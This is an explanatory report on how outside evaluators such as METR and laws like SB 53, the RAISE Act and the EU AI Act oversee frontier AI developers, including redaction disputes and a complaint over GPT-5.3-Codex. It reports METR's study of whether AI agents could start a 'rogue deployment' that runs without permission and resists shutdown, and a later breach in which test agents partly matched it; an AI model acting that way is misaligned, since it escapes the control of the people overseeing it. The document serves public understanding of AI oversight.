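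Anthropic told METR that it had cut confidential details because they might help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is now its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

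This argument is reasonable, because if a particular technique lets AI speed up research, publishing it would help the least careful developers too. But withholding those details also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell which passages it removed for which reason. McCandlish is also one of the two people who approve the company's Risk Reports, so he was defending limits on evidence that could show whether his own judgement about the threshold was right.

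Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that publishing conclusions isn't enough. She argued that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so outside investigators should mostly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and independent scientists could disagree with the investigators. Other experts could also judge the investigation, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. METR's November report fell short of this standard, as METR acknowledged.

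The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Officials could then check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the details, if they kept the report secret and had someone who could understand it.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic agreed to better terms on 15 October. It gave six METR employees the kind of access that Amodei had proposed for embedded evaluators in September, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can redact limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

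Most outside evaluators have much weaker rights than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish freely. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

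METR began the work for its November report under an earlier agreement, so the report didn't test the new terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's judgement of misalignment risk, also fell under the older terms. It relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it entirely, though it removed nothing. If METR repeats its study of research speed as an embedded evaluator, Anthropic may find it harder to remove so much, because much of the data METR saw doesn't obviously belong in any of the named categories.

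Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that this will be enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he wants their number to grow as the models become more capable.

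The volume of test runs is a problem. If each of the six METR employees read 50 a day, they would need 470 working days to read the 141,006 that Anthropic searched in July. But Anthropic's search found three incidents in only a day, so a small team with good search tools can probably check a specific suspicion quickly, though it is much less likely to find a problem nobody has thought of.

Anthropic missed a gap in its own safeguards for 11 months. In May 2025 it introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but the filters didn't run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. The gap affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone reading the company's description of its safeguards would have had no reason to suspect this. An embedded evaluator could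 have found the gap by asking for proof that the filters covered every group of users, but only if they had thought to ask.

If METR's staff discovered a dangerous model the day before its launch, they could warn executives and threaten to publish their findings. That might well work, since few companies would want to launch a model during a public dispute with their own evaluator. But the executives could still launch it, and Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily.

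### What companies could leave out of METR's industry review

An outside evaluator that depends on companies for access may also soften its criticism. METR acknowledges this risk in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR examine their best internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored the models.

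METR investigated whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small one but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down, and it expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the published report. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the study without METR telling the public, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then withdrew. The four that stayed could remove or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.

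METR also admits that its need for good relationships influenced smaller decisions. It rarely pushed back on redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant. None of this makes the main finding wrong, and METR stands by it. But customers and legislators can't learn from the report which of the four companies was the most careless.

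The Hugging Face breach four months later partly matched the kind of event METR had been studying, although the agents had started in an authorised test and OpenAI could still shut them down. METR had identified the general danger but had no power to make OpenAI fix its monitoring.

METR's terms have varied a lot from one project to the next:

| METR's work | What it could examine | What the companies could do |
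|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Internal models and private information from four companies | Leave silently or redact their own information |
| Review of misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto or redact the review |
| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact anything not already public |
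| Embedded evaluation, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can see | Redact a few named kinds of information |

### What the laws require

A law can make a company share information with outsiders even when it would rather not. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. They must report on each new frontier model when they release it and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which could cover a model like Model 2 that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

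SB 53 doesn't let California block a release, but the state's attorney general can sue afterwards for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned about that much every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026, so the bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), written on the day the governor was due to sign the act, described it as effectively California's law.

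New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated that prohibition away. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar prohibition, SB 1047, in 2024.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce the largest risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue, which for Anthropic could be over $1 billion.

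The Commission got these enforcement powers in August 2026. Developers don't need its permission to launch a model, so it would normally act once the model was on sale. The Act mostly covers models on the European market, so it is a weak protection against accidents during training or internal testing. AI companies gave other reasons for the holds they announced in 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission would use its power to withdraw a model.

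Governments have blocked AI products under other laws. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month, until OpenAI made changes, and in 2025 it acted against DeepSeek. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 over its sexualised images. Officials can evidently act quickly against a product already causing visible harm, but none of these cases required them to judge whether a model might cause a catastrophe.

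In the White House Accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent evaluations. The Associated Press reported that the agreement also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so no court could enforce it, though a company that broke its promises might anger the president.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Who can stop a release |
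|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Follow a published framework, report on new models and incidents | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Test models, reduce major risks, report incidents | The European Commission, normally after launch |
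| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary independent evaluations and internal controls | Nobody |

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, so a dispute can easily depend on how the company worded them. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cyber ability, a classification the company made as a precaution. Within days The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra protections in case such a model acted against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

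OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied. It said its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had intended the extra protections only for models that combined High cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for that long. The Midas Project replied, in effect, that the law requires very little if a company can write its own plan and then fail to follow it.

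California's attorney general wouldn't say whether he was investigating. By the time he sued OpenAI in November, GPT-5.3-Codex had been on the market for nine months and OpenAI had released several more capable models. Any penalty would come too late to affect the February release.

The case also suggests that companies might respond to such laws by making their promises vaguer. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer that fears a lawsuit could replace a specific promise with one that is easier to keep but protects the public less. To prevent this, legislators would have to set some minimum requirements.

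### The case against outside control

An outside veto needs people who understand frontier models, and there aren't many. METR is one of the best-known groups, but it didn't expect Anthropic to speed up as much as it did. It had to revise its view of the obstacles several times, even with regular help from two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up. A new government agency would probably do worse, at least at first. Anthropic's staff also found some of the same questions difficult, so leaving the decision to the company wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

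Reviews also take time. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. If the company is working twice as fast as before, it made about 22 weeks' worth of progress at its earlier pace during that time. With a review this long before every launch, evaluators might examine models that the company had already replaced internally. Patients, businesses and researchers would also have to wait for useful models that were safe all along.

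Suppose that one in 100 models that pass a company's own checks would cause $200 billion of harm, and that an outside review catches half of these. A government would have to review 200 models, on average, to prevent one disaster, so each review would be worthwhile only if the delay cost society less than $1 billion. If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the limit would be $10 million, and even a short delay could cost more than that. The case for a veto therefore depends on how dangerous the models are, and it is much weaker for a minor update than for a model with new abilities.

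Critics also worry that companies will capture whoever checks them. METR's softer wording in the Frontier Risk Report is a mild example. A worse one is the certification of the 737 MAX, where Boeing's own employees did much of the FAA's work. A voluntary scheme makes capture easier because each company chooses its evaluator and can end the arrangement. A law could assign evaluators to companies and pay them from a common fund. It would be harder to stop evaluators from going easy on companies where they hope to work later.

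Finally, an American veto wouldn't reach rivals abroad. European law covers foreign models sold in the EU, but the Commission can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. In China, developers generally need official clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public. Those reviews have concentrated on political content, so they may do little to catch a model that can attack computer systems or help someone make a weapon. But Chinese companies have kept releasing competitive models under these rules, which shows that a government can require approval before launch without ending its AI industry.
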